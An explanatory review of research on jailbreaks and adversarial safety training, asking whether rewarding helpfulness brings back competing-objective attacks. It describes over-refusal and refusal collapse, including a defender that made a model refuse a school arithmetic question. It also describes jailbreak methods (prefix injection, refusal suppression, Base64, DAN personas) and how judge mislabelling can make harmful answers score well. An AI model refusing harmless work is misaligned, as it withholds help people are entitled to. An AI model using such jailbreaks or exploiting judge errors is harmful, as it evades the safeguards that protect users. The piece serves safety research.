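# Does Pressure to Be Helpful Bring Back Jailbreaks That Adversarial Training Had Stopped?

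## What is a competing-objective jailbreak, and what is helpfulness pressure?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a harmful request placed inside a framing, such as a role to play or a hypothetical scenario, that leaves the harmful intent unchanged but makes the model less likely to refuse.

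Developers respond by training models on the attacks. This makes the models harder to jailbreak, but they often become less useful because they start refusing ordinary requests too. Developers then try to make the models more helpful again, which might let the old jailbreaks back in. Whether it does depends on why jailbreaks work, and the usual explanation starts with how a chat model is made.

### How a chat model acquires conflicting aims

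Training has roughly three parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge and a strong tendency to continue any text as similar texts usually do. Instruction training then teaches it to do what users ask, and safety training teaches it to refuse some requests.

Developers often run the last two together by reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common form of the objective is to maximise the average of

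R(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer and R the judge's score. π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_ref the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it, usually the same model before this stage. The second term charges the model for drifting away from its earlier self, and β sets the price. Without some such charge, training can wander off into strings that score well and mean nothing. The cost is that safety training never works on a blank page. A refusal that the earlier model would almost never have produced at that point in a text is an expensive one, and the score has to pay for it.

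### Two ways for safety training to fail

The idea that jailbreaks exploit this conflict goes back to *Jailbroken* (2023). In that paper, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed that most of the assorted jailbreaks then circulating on social media exploit two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Suppose a developer trains a book-club assistant never to give away the ending of a novel, and a user asks for a plot summary in a fixed format whose last heading is the final chapter. Instruction training rewards following the format, and pretraining favours finishing a summary once it has begun, since summaries rarely stop partway. Only the spoiler training discourages revealing the ending, and the assistant may reveal it anyway, which would be a competing-objective failure. Now suppose the user asks about the ending in Morse code. The assistant learned Morse code in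 pretraining, but every example in its spoiler training was in plain English, so it answers as if the rule did not exist. This is mismatched generalization, because the rule fails on a kind of input that the spoiler training did not cover, without any objective competing with it.

Wei and colleagues built attacks based on each principle and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models in spring 2023 and have long since been superseded. Two of the attacks isolate competing objectives. In prefix injection, the attacker gets the model to open its answer with words that a refusal would very rarely follow in ordinary text. In refusal suppression, the attacker sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of refusals. Both attacks rely on developers penalising models for refusing harmless instructions, because an instruction about openings or style looks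 harmless on its own.

The test set was 32 harmful requests, mostly drawn or adapted from the companies' safety testing. Against GPT-4, prefix injection worked on 22% of them, and on 6% when the researchers replaced the opening with a neutral greeting. Refusal suppression worked on 25%, and on none when they inverted the rules. The second comparison is more convincing, because the first amounts to about seven successes against two. Against Claude v1.3, prefix injection never worked, and refusal suppression worked on 16%.

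The strongest attacks against both models, though, were combinations. One that mixed techniques from both failure modes had a success rate of 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude v1.3, and an attacker who could pick the best attack for each request succeeded on every request. The two failure modes are therefore better understood as components that a jailbreak can combine than as separate categories of jailbreak. The evidence for the mechanism is also indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged, because they had no access to either model's internals or training.

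They expected larger models to fix neither problem. Mismatched generalization could get worse, since larger models gain new skills that safety training may not have covered. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in Base64, a way of encoding data as text, while GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%. They blamed competing objectives on the training objective itself, which trades off safety against staying close to the pretrained model, regardless of that model's size.

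*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by these two modes. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes what looks like the same conflict in prompts that stop mid-text. Safety tuning on such prompts improved the model's resistance to complete prompts more than its resistance to incomplete ones. The paper attributes this to a conflict between refusing abruptly and the model's pretrained tendency to continue a text coherently.

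Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and in 2023 every role-play attack on it failed. It also refused a harmless request that used the same role-play format.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand attacks by training it on them. The simplest version uses a fixed collection of attack prompts. In attacker-defender training, the attacks keep changing. One model rewrites requests into harder prompts, another answers them, and a judge scores the exchange. Both models learn from the score. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a single model for both roles in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) use two separate models in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, because they argue that a model able to write good attacks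 when prompted is unsafe as a defender.

A defender can win such a game by declining everything, and adversarially trained models sometimes do, an outcome called refusal collapse. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model that refuses every prompt would be perfectly harmless and completely useless. The more common, partial version is false refusal, also called over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Typical examples are questions about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) or gut a fish. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) reports that safety training still often causes false refusals.

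### What the experiments count

Two numbers run through the literature. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the attack prompts aimed at a harmful behaviour y, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Benign compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, so higher is better. Some papers report its mirror image, the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

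Attack success rate and compliance mean little on their own, since a model in refusal collapse has an ideal attack success rate and a model that answers everything has ideal compliance. They also must be judged separately. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to explain how to kill a Python process. A needless refusal and a correct explanation are both harmless text, so a classifier that looks only for harm cannot tell them apart.

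The same test sets come up again and again:

- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), has a harmful half of 2,000 jailbreaks composed from tactics found in real chat logs, and a much smaller "half" of 250 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.
- HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone. Researchers either attack a model afresh on these behaviours or reuse attacks that others computed earlier against other models.
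- DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", consists of jailbreaks that assign the model a persona without rules. It comes from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, who collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from online communities.
- WildGuardTest holds 1,725 prompts with responses, direct and adversarial, which human annotators labelled for harm and refusal. Robustness experiments use its harmful prompts.
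- XSTest pairs 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe with 200 prompts that really are unsafe.
- OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, offers 80,000 safe prompts that models are likely to refuse, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as a control. Liu and colleagues use only the toxic ones, so in their results a high OR-Bench score means that the model refuses harm.
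- AlpacaEval measures the quality of ordinary answers. A judge model compares replies to 805 everyday instructions with a baseline model's replies and computes a win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a correction for the judge's taste for long answers.

None of these sets contains only competing-objective attacks. DAN comes closest, because its prompts give the model many instructions about how to play the character. WildJailbreak combines two to seven tactics in each prompt, and the ready-made HarmBench attacks that Liu and colleagues use come from fifteen methods. A change in the score on either of these two sets could come from competing objectives, mismatched generalization or both.

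Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused toxic prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Because this compares finished products from many developers, we cannot infer from it how deliberately raising one of the two refusal rates in a single model would affect the other.

### Three kinds of helpfulness pressure

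Helpfulness pressure is any reward, constraint, training data or intervention that makes a model more willing to answer. These forms of pressure are quite different, and the differences determine how each affects the model's response to a harmful prompt.

The most selective kind of helpfulness pressure rewards answers to harmless prompts only. Liu and colleagues give their defender a bonus for answering a harmless prompt or refusing a harmful one, and an equal penalty for refusing a harmless prompt or answering a harmful one. Their attacker's rewards are the opposite, so it can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless prompt. Paulus and colleagues have a judge compare two answers at a time. On harmless requests the more compliant answer wins, and on harmful ones the winner is the better deflection, meaning safe information on a related subject. This kind of pressure is only as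 selective as the labels that mark prompts as harmful or harmless. Liu and colleagues use a classifier to label each rewritten prompt, while Paulus and colleagues keep the original request's label and discard rewrites that change the request's meaning.

A broader kind of helpfulness pressure rewards good conversation in general. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game alone could produce models that were safe and seldom over-refused but wrote worse answers, as measured by AlpacaEval. To fix this, they mixed in ordinary imitation training on 30,000 examples, half of them harmless WildJailbreak prompts and half from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The original model wrote the answers, and the researchers filtered out harmful ones and mistaken refusals. The added data neither rewards harmful answers nor teaches refusal, but it takes up a share of each training step.

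The most extreme form of helpfulness pressure is pressure to answer anything. Developers rarely apply it on purpose, but they can create it by leaving refusals out of the training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* removed all examples with refusals from a general instruction dataset, because many of those refusals contradicted themselves, and trained a model on the rest. This model's false refusal rate on XSTest was only slightly lower than that of a model trained on the full dataset (8.4% versus 9.6%), but the success rate of plain harmful requests from HarmBench rose from 20.8% to 59.1%, and that of DAN jailbreaks from 49.7% to 66.0%.

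Removing refusal from a finished model has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues tested such a version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The share of XSTest's safe prompts it answered rose from 92.4% to 98.8%, while attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 67.5% to 99.1%. Rewarding harmful answers directly is more extreme. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models comply with harmful requests, training each on only eight examples from one category of harm. The models ended up with similar internal representations whichever category they had trained on.

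There is little dispute that indiscriminate pressure makes a model less safe. It is still an open question whether the two milder kinds do the same to a model that has already learned to resist attacks. Answering it takes a fair comparison, because the strength of the attack alone can hide the effect. Paulus and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 31.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on HarmBench's ready-made attacks. Against the same model, PAIR, in which another language model revises the prompt in response to the target's answers, reached 45.0%, and GCG, which searches for attack strings using the target's internals, reached 61.6%. PAIR and GCG are both adaptive attacks, meaning they adjust to the model under test. The scoring matters as well. On WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues report 86.4% for Qwen2.5-7B before any extra training, while Paulus and colleagues,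 with GPT-4o as the judge, report 69.6%.

The question is whether more helpfulness pressure makes a model give harmful answers more often. A researcher can test this with two models that have the same starting point and the same adversarial training, and differ only in how much helpfulness pressure they received. Both models face the same competing-objective attacks, or an attacker with the same method and budget adapts to each, and one judge scores all the answers.

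## Why do adversarially trained models refuse too much, and how is helpfulness put back?

If a defender trains only on attacks, and scores +1 for each harmless answer and −1 for each harmful one, its best policy is to refuse everything. A refusal is always harmless, so it always scores +1. A useful answer can score no higher, and a defender that tries to be useful will sometimes misjudge an attack and lose points. Refusing everything is also easy to learn, because it doesn't require telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

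The penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the β term in the usual training objective, does little to prevent over-refusal because training computes it only on the prompts in the batch. If those are all attacks, the term doesn't penalize the model for starting to refuse questions about recipes. Whether the model does so depends on how far refusal generalizes from attacks to ordinary requests.

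### Refusal collapse in practice

The most extreme example is latent adversarial training, in which the attack alters the model's internal activations instead of its prompt. Liu and colleagues compared this method with their own. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 92.4% to 0.4%, or one prompt out of 250. On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. The method also cut the success rate of DAN jailbreaks from 54.0% to 1.0% on Llama and from 39.0% to zero on Qwen.

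The Llama model still answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which look like jailbreaks. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse pattern in Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning on plain harmful requests with no attacker involved. That model answered 99.6% of XSTest's safe prompts but only 49.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless ones, down from 99.2%. A model can evidently refuse many harmless prompts of one kind while answering nearly all of another, so a single test of false refusal can miss the problem.

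The latent-training figures probably understate what the method can do, because Liu and colleagues ran it as a baseline and note that it is sensitive to choices such as which layers of the network to target. A defence can also be strong without making compliance collapse. In the same comparison, a method called circuit breakers cut DAN's success on Llama to 5.0% and left XSTest compliance at 93.6%, although it barely protected Qwen.

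The cause is clearer in an example from *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A small defender model writes a safety note that goes before the user's prompt, and a larger, unmodified model reads both. When the defender was trained only on attacks, it learned to write notes calling for refusal whatever the prompt was. For a school arithmetic question about children chasing an ice cream truck, it wrote that the question was an attempt to get past safety filters with a hypothetical scenario. Llama 3.1 70B had solved the problem correctly without the note, but refused to answer when the note was added. This is one illustrative case, not a measured rate.

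Their remedy was to mix harmless questions into the training and score them differently:

- on an attack, the defender scores 0, ½ or 1, depending on whether a judge rates the final answer unsafe, controversial or safe;
- on a harmless question, it scores C × [0.8 + 0.2 × max(0, 1 − |y|/L)], where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, |y| is the length of the answer and L is the maximum length.

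A refusal to do arithmetic is a wrong answer, so it now scores zero. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that a stand-in model reliably answered correctly, so that a wrong answer would point to a bad note. But then nearly every answer got the same score, which left training with no differences to learn from. The length bonus created differences by giving shorter correct answers a higher score.

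This remedy is incomplete because arithmetic questions look nothing like jailbreaks. A defender could get a perfect score by treating school maths as safe and everything else as suspect. To learn to tell attacks from harmless prompts, it needs harmless prompts that it could mistake for attacks.

### Self-RedTeam: scoring refusals as well as harm

Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' system, starts with 26,000 plain requests, called seeds, half of them harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each group, and the defender receives the others unchanged. The attacker tries to hide the intent of the harmful seeds and to make the harmless ones look like jailbreaks while keeping them harmless. Liu and colleagues consider the harmless seeds critical for preventing blanket refusal.

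WildGuard, a safety classifier, then makes three judgements: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender's score for the exchange is

R_D = R_harm + R_refusal

R_harm is +h for a harmless answer and −h for a harmful one. R_refusal is +f when the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and −f when it does the opposite. The attacker gets −R_D. Both roles also get a small score for keeping their private reasoning separate from their public answer, and the attacker gets another for a rewritten prompt that still has its seed's label. Adding h and f together gives the defender these totals:

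| WildGuard's label for the prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
| Harmless | h − f | h + f | −h + f |

In the bottom row, the scores for a refusal and a useful answer differ only by f, the refusal term. If Self-RedTeam had included harmless prompts but left out this term, refusing them would have scored as well as answering them. Training therefore needs both harmless prompts and a reward for answering them. In the top row, a harmless answer to a harmful prompt scores lower than a refusal, which discourages the defender from giving whatever safe help it could.

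We can also work out from the table how cautious the best defender would be. Suppose it cannot be sure whether a prompt is harmful and puts the chance at q. To keep things simple, suppose also that it must either refuse or comply outright, and that complying with a harmful prompt always produces a harmful answer. Refusing then has an expected score of (h + f)q + (h − f)(1 − q), and complying has an expected score of (h + f)(1 − 2q). Refusing is better whenever

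q > f / (h + 2f)

When f = 0, the threshold is zero, so the defender should refuse anything with any chance of being harmful, which is refusal collapse again. The threshold rises with f but stays below one half.

That upper limit matters because half of the seeds are harmful. A defender that can't tell which prompts are harmful should set q to one half and refuse them all, however large f is. On its own, the refusal term rewards telling harmful and harmless prompts apart rather than answering, so the defender will stop refusing only as far as it learns to distinguish them. An attacker that becomes very good at making the two look alike would push it back towards refusing everything. This may partly explain why false refusals can persist under this reward. For instance, when Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without written-out reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless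 prompts, even with both the refusal term and the harmless seeds in place.

The game also gives the defender no reason to write well. A curt answer to a harmless prompt and an excellent one both score h + f. The optional imitation training on harmless prompts makes up for this. Its loss is

L_SFT = −E[log π(y|x)]

where x is a harmless prompt, y is the stored answer, and the average runs over the stored examples. Lowering this loss makes the stored answers more probable. Since the original model wrote them, along with reasoning that could have led to each one, the defender is learning to imitate its former self on ordinary requests. In effect, the term holds the model near its starting point on the very prompts that an attack-only batch would leave unprotected. Each training step combines the gradients from the game and from the imitation, so the two pull on the model at the same time.

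### MAGIC: using the seed's label

Wen and colleagues use almost the same reward in their system, MAGIC, but train separate models as attacker and defender. They argue that if one model played both roles, the opposing objectives would produce conflicting updates to the same parameters. They first teach the attacker 20 ways of rewriting a request, then train the two models in alternation on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless seeds. The judge is Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, and answers it rates "controversial" count as harmful.

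They set h = 1.0 and f = 0.5, so the calculation above gives a threshold of one quarter. Under the same simplifying assumptions, a defender that refuses everything averages 1.0 per prompt, one that complies with everything averages 0, and one that never makes a mistake averages 1.5. The entire incentive to be helpful is therefore half a point per prompt. They also set β to zero, which removes the penalty for drifting from the defender's original behaviour. MAGIC has no imitation term either, so its helpfulness depends on the refusal term and the harmless seeds.

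The important difference between MAGIC and Self-RedTeam is how they decide whether a refusal was right. Self-RedTeam uses the classifier's label for the rewritten prompt, while MAGIC uses the seed's label. Each choice has a weakness. A disguise good enough to fool the defender may also fool Self-RedTeam's classifier, and the defender then loses f for a correct refusal. MAGIC avoids this mistake because rewriting a prompt doesn't change the label of its seed.

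But a rewrite can change what a prompt asks for. If MAGIC's attacker turns a harmless seed into a harmful request, the defender scores 0.5 for rightly refusing it, when it could have scored 1.5 by answering a faithful rewrite. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus for correct formatting, so the attacker gains a point from the change. Its instructions are to preserve the seed's meaning, but its score includes no penalty for changing it. Attackers do change the meaning in practice. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded an attacker only for successful attacks, it rewrote a request for someone's social security number as a prompt containing only formatting rules. With MAGIC's reward, a defender would lose points for answering that prompt.

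### AdvGame: comparing two answers

AdvGame, the system of Paulus and colleagues, has no h or f to set. They argue that language models are poor at giving answers consistent scores but better at choosing between two answers, so their judge only makes comparisons. For a seed s, a rewritten prompt x and two candidate answers y and y′, the probability that y wins is

- P_comply(y beats y′ | s) if the seed is harmless;
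- P_deflect(y beats y′ | s) if the seed is harmful;
- ½ if x no longer means the same as s.

P_comply is the judge's preference for the more compliant answer, and P_deflect is its preference for the better deflection. The last line handles the drift that MAGIC's reward does not address. When a rewrite has changed the meaning of its seed, neither answer has an advantage, so the defender learns nothing systematic from it.

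In the simplest version of AdvGame, each comparison then enters a loss taken from direct preference optimization, a method for training on preferences without computing scores:

−log σ( β [ log (π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log (π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

Here y_w is the winning answer, y_l is the losing one, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The two logarithms measure how much more probable each answer is than under the reference model. Training reduces the loss by raising the winning answer's logarithm relative to the losing answer's.

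With these comparisons, blanket refusal is a poor strategy, because a refusal loses to any answer that complies on a harmless seed, and a flat refusal should lose to a good deflection on a harmful one. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, by contrast, give refusals the highest score on harmful prompts.

Paulus and colleagues also changed the attacker's objective. In Self-RedTeam the attacker's objective is the reverse of the defender's, which they think makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker that got the defender to produce gibberish would win, because gibberish neither complies nor deflects. They therefore swapped the defender's preferences for harmful and harmless requests instead of reversing them. On a harmful seed the attacker wins with the prompt that draws the more compliant answer, and on a harmless seed with the prompt that draws the better deflection. The attacker can succeed only by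 getting the defender to mistake one kind of request for the other. Half of its effort therefore goes into provoking false refusals, and the defender trains against the results.

### AdvGRPO: a separate score for helpfulness

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe a system called AdvGRPO that measures helpfulness directly. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC record only whether the defender refused. In AdvGRPO, GPT-4.1 grades each answer between 0 and 1 on one of two scales. On attacks, A measures how far the answer fulfils the harmful objective, and the defender receives 1 − A. On harmless requests, H measures how well the answer fits the request and how detailed it is. The defender maximises

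E_attacks[1 − A] + E_harmless[H]

and every batch contains both kinds of request, which Bullwinkel and colleagues include specifically to prevent the defender from refusing everything. A refusal still scores close to 1 on an attack, but close to 0 on a harmless request. Unlike the refusal term in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, H also distinguishes a thorough answer from a lazy one.

The scores do not go into training as they are. For each request the defender writes a group of answers, and each score r in the group becomes

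z = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation on that scale, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. AdvGRPO then weights these values, adds them where a request has more than one scale, and rescales them across the whole batch. The effect is easiest to see with two answers. If they score 0 and 1, they become −1 and +1. If they score 0.8 and 0.9, they also become −1 and +1. A slight difference in helpfulness can therefore push the model as hard as the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one. How strong the helpfulness pressure is depends mostly on the weights and on the share of harmless requests in the batch, and very little on the size of the raw scores.

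Bullwinkel and colleagues normalise each scale separately because a scale that varies little can otherwise have almost no effect when added to one that varies a lot. In three runs of each version, replacing separate normalisation with a simple weighted sum barely changed XSTest compliance, from 95.6% to 96.8%, so their results do not support the idea that separate normalisation keeps safety from outweighing helpfulness. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 30.4%, although it varied so much between runs that the size of the increase is uncertain.

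The formulas suggest why. Each request to the defender is scored on only one scale, A or H, so no second scale can outweigh it. The attacker, however, gets several scores for the same prompt, one for the defender's answer and at least one for the prompt itself. Separate normalisation more likely helps by training a better attacker, which makes the defender more robust.

This design could still leave false refusals, because the attacker works only on harmful objectives and the harmless requests reach the defender in plain form. The defender could learn to help with anything plainly worded and deflect anything that resembles a jailbreak, without being penalized in training. The systems that disguise their harmless seed requests prevent this.

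The other problem arises if a defender has already collapsed. When every answer in a group gets the same score, σ is zero, and AdvGRPO discards the group. A model that refused a harmless question every time would score about zero every time, so it could not learn to answer from that question. MAGIC also compares answers within a group, and AdvGame's judge would have little reason to prefer one flat refusal to another. Helpfulness pressure of this sort can keep a model from collapsing, but it may have little effect once the model has stopped answering. Bullwinkel and colleagues started with a defender that answered nearly all harmless requests and mixed harmless requests into its training from start to finish, and its helpfulness score stayed high throughout.

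### What the safety theorems assume

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both prove that the defender is safe at the end point of the game. Both proofs rely on refusal as a fallback, so a penalty for refusing may affect whether they hold.

Liu and colleagues consider a game in which the defender tries to maximise a score r(x, y) for its answer y to the prompt x, and the attacker tries to minimise it. The score is −1 for a harmful answer and at least 0 for a harmless one. They prove that at any Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone, the defender's answer to every prompt satisfies r(x, y) ≥ 0 and so is harmless.

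The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives a harmful answer to some prompt x₀. An attacker could send x₀ every time and hold the defender's score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's score at equilibrium is −1. But the defender could score at least 0 against any attacker by refusing everything. It would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption that it was at equilibrium.

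Wen and colleagues model the exchange as a sequence in which the defender sees the prompt before replying. They use subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of equilibrium in which the defender must give a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They assume that every prompt x has a refusal or other safe fallback y_ref with a score r(x, y_ref) ≥ 0, and prove that every answer y the equilibrium defender might give also satisfies r(x, y) ≥ 0. This follows because a best reply gives only answers with the highest available score, which is at least the fallback's score.

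Wen and colleagues consider their result stronger because they read Liu and colleagues' theorem as a guarantee about averages. Suppose a defender chose its answers at random, scoring +1 60% of the time and −1 otherwise. Its average would be +0.2, so it would pass a test of averages despite often giving harmful answers. The theorem in *MAGIC* rules this out. However, neither theorem shows that training ever reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one exactly is difficult in practice. A defender that refused everything would also meet both definitions of safety, so the theorems don't guarantee that the model will be useful.

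Both proofs require that a refusal never score below zero. Liu and colleagues state this as an assumption that a bare refusal scores exactly zero, because it is safe but of low quality. The substantive requirement is that a refusal score higher than a harmful answer to the same prompt. The zero is only a convention, since adding the same amount to every score would not change which answer is best.

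A penalty for false refusals can undermine this. In an appendix on the scope of their theorem, Liu and colleagues include the refusal term in the score the theorem covers, so refusing a prompt labeled harmless scores h − f (see the table above). The argument holds if f is smaller than h, because this score is still positive. If f is larger than h, the refusal scores below zero and the proof can no longer use refusal as a fallback. A harmful answer to the same prompt would then score f − h, which is above zero, so the theorem's test would count it as safe. MAGIC's values, h = 1.0 and f = 0.5, avoid this problem. A false refusal scores +0.5, every harmless answer scores at least that much, and no harmful answer scores more than −0.5.

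The same appendix has a second problem, which does not depend on the size of f. To show that their theorem still holds with the extra terms in the real training objective, Liu and colleagues treat some requirements as limits on the players' strategies. One such limit forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests. They conclude that the theorem applies unchanged to this restricted game. But the proof relies on comparing the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, and it can no longer do so because the new limit rules out that second defender.

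The argument can be repaired by comparing the equilibrium defender with one that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely. This requires assuming instead that every prompt has at least one safe answer that the rules allow. The theorem in *MAGIC* already leaves room for such an answer, since its fallback need not be a refusal. The assumption is easy to accept for a request that really is harmless. It is much less secure for a harmful request that the classifier has mislabelled as harmless, because the defender is not allowed to refuse it and would have to find some other safe reply.

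## How could helpfulness pressure make these attacks work again?

Rewarding a model for answering harmless requests could make it more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even though this is not meant to reward harmful answers. This could happen because the model is unsure which requests are harmful, because the judge that scores its answers makes mistakes, or because the model learned only a superficial way of refusing.

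### A moving threshold

A model can only estimate whether a request is harmful. As an illustration, not a published result, suppose that it gains B by answering a harmless request, loses C by answering a harmful one, and gets nothing for refusing. If it puts the probability of harm at p, answering is worth (1 − p)B − pC on average. It should therefore answer whenever

p < B / (B + C)

With B = 1 and C = 9, the threshold is 0.10, so the model still refuses a harmful request that a jailbreak has disguised well enough to be rated 0.20. If the developer then finds too many false refusals and raises B to 3, the threshold rises to 0.25. The model now answers the same request, even though its estimate and the penalty for harm haven't changed. It would still refuse the undisguised request, which it might rate 0.95, so a test that used only plain harmful requests would miss this failure.

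Self-RedTeam's reward fits this pattern, with B = 2f and C = 2h + 2f, where h is the weight on harmlessness and f is the weight on correct refusals. Raising f increases both B and C, so the threshold stays below one half. With a reward that raises only B, the threshold can go above one half.

So far the attack works only by lowering p. A competing-objective jailbreak also adds an instruction that training rewards the model for following, such as a required opening. If following it is worth K and a refusal forfeits K, the model should answer whenever

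p < (B + K) / (B + C)

With B = 1, C = 9 and K = 1, the threshold doubles to 0.20. If K is larger than C, the model should answer even when the request is certain to be harmful. Pressure to answer anything acts like applying K to every prompt, so we should expect it to do more damage than a reward given only for harmless prompts.

### Moving the threshold versus telling requests apart

False refusals can fall because the model has become more willing to answer everything or because it has become better at recognising harmless requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate these with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and FA the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts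 a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

discriminability = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Higher discriminability means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A higher criterion means that the model is less inclined to refuse anything.

As an illustration, suppose a model's estimates of harm follow two bell curves of equal width, one for attacks and one for harmless prompts that resemble attacks. If the model refuses 95% of the attacks and 30% of the harmless prompts, its discriminability, which measures how well it separates the two, is 2.17. If a developer cuts false refusals to 10% only by raising the criterion, the estimated harm at which the model refuses, it will refuse only 81% of attacks, so attack success rises from 5% to 19%. To keep attack success at 5%, discriminability would have to rise to 2.93.

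Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models under system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the user's message. Every model refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing unsafe requests than when told to prioritise direct answers. The average criterion, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.302 under the first instruction and 0.553 under the second. The type of instruction had a much larger effect on the criterion than on discriminability (partial η², a measure of effect size, was 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for discriminability). Making the instructions more explicit lowered the criterion from 0.506 to 0.363, while discriminability stayed at about 2.4.

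The experiment shows that an easily applied form of helpfulness pressure mostly moves the threshold. It doesn't show that training would do the same, and it used plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. It also tested the three newest proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra, on only 28 to 30 requests each because of cost.

Some evidence about training comes from a different kind of decision, whether to use a tool. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a tool made sense in a described situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They then trained four models in two ways, either to imitate a copy of themselves whose internal activations had been shifted towards answering yes, or to give the correct answers. For Qwen3.5-9B, imitation made the model more likely to approve of using tools but left its sensitivity, a measure of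 how well it told sensible uses from others, almost unchanged (0.75 before and 0.73 after). Training on correct answers raised sensitivity to 1.22 and accuracy from 65% to 83%.

So labelled examples can improve discrimination where a general push towards "yes" does not. But the improvement in sensitivity did not reliably carry over to other tasks, while the readiness to act appeared on all six outside benchmarks. If refusals behave like this, training on harmless lookalikes could teach a model to recognise those lookalikes while making it more willing to answer unfamiliar attacks. This is an extrapolation, since Dong and colleagues studied tool use, not refusals.

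### Mislabelled prompts

Self-RedTeam's judge labels the prompt that the attacker wrote, not the seed it came from. Suppose the attacker disguises a harmful seed and the judge calls the result harmless with probability m, but always judges the defender's answer correctly. Averaging the reward over the two possible labels gives the following scores, again as an illustration and not a published result:

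| Defender's answer to the disguised prompt | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Refusal | h + f(1 − 2m) |
| Safe answer that is not a refusal | h − f(1 − 2m) |
| Harmful answer | −h − f(1 − 2m) |

A harmful answer scores higher than a refusal when

m > (1 + h/f) / 2

If f = h, the right-hand side is 1, so this never happens. If f = 2h, it happens once the judge calls more than 75% of such prompts harmless. That would be a very high average error rate for a judge, but m need not be an average. An attacker that finds one style of disguise that nearly always fools the judge can use it repeatedly, and m is close to 1 for those prompts. Liu and colleagues do not report h and f, so we can't tell whether Self-RedTeam is exposed to this.

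A harmful answer is never the defender's best option, because a safe answer that isn't a refusal always scores 2h more. Such an answer also scores higher than a refusal when m is above one half. The judge's mistake therefore rewards a defender for giving general safety advice in response to a disguised request for a weapon, which is not a bad outcome. The danger is greater for a model that can only refuse or comply.

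It is also greater if the judge misses harm in the answer. If it detects a harmful answer with probability d, the condition becomes

m > (1 + d·h/f) / 2

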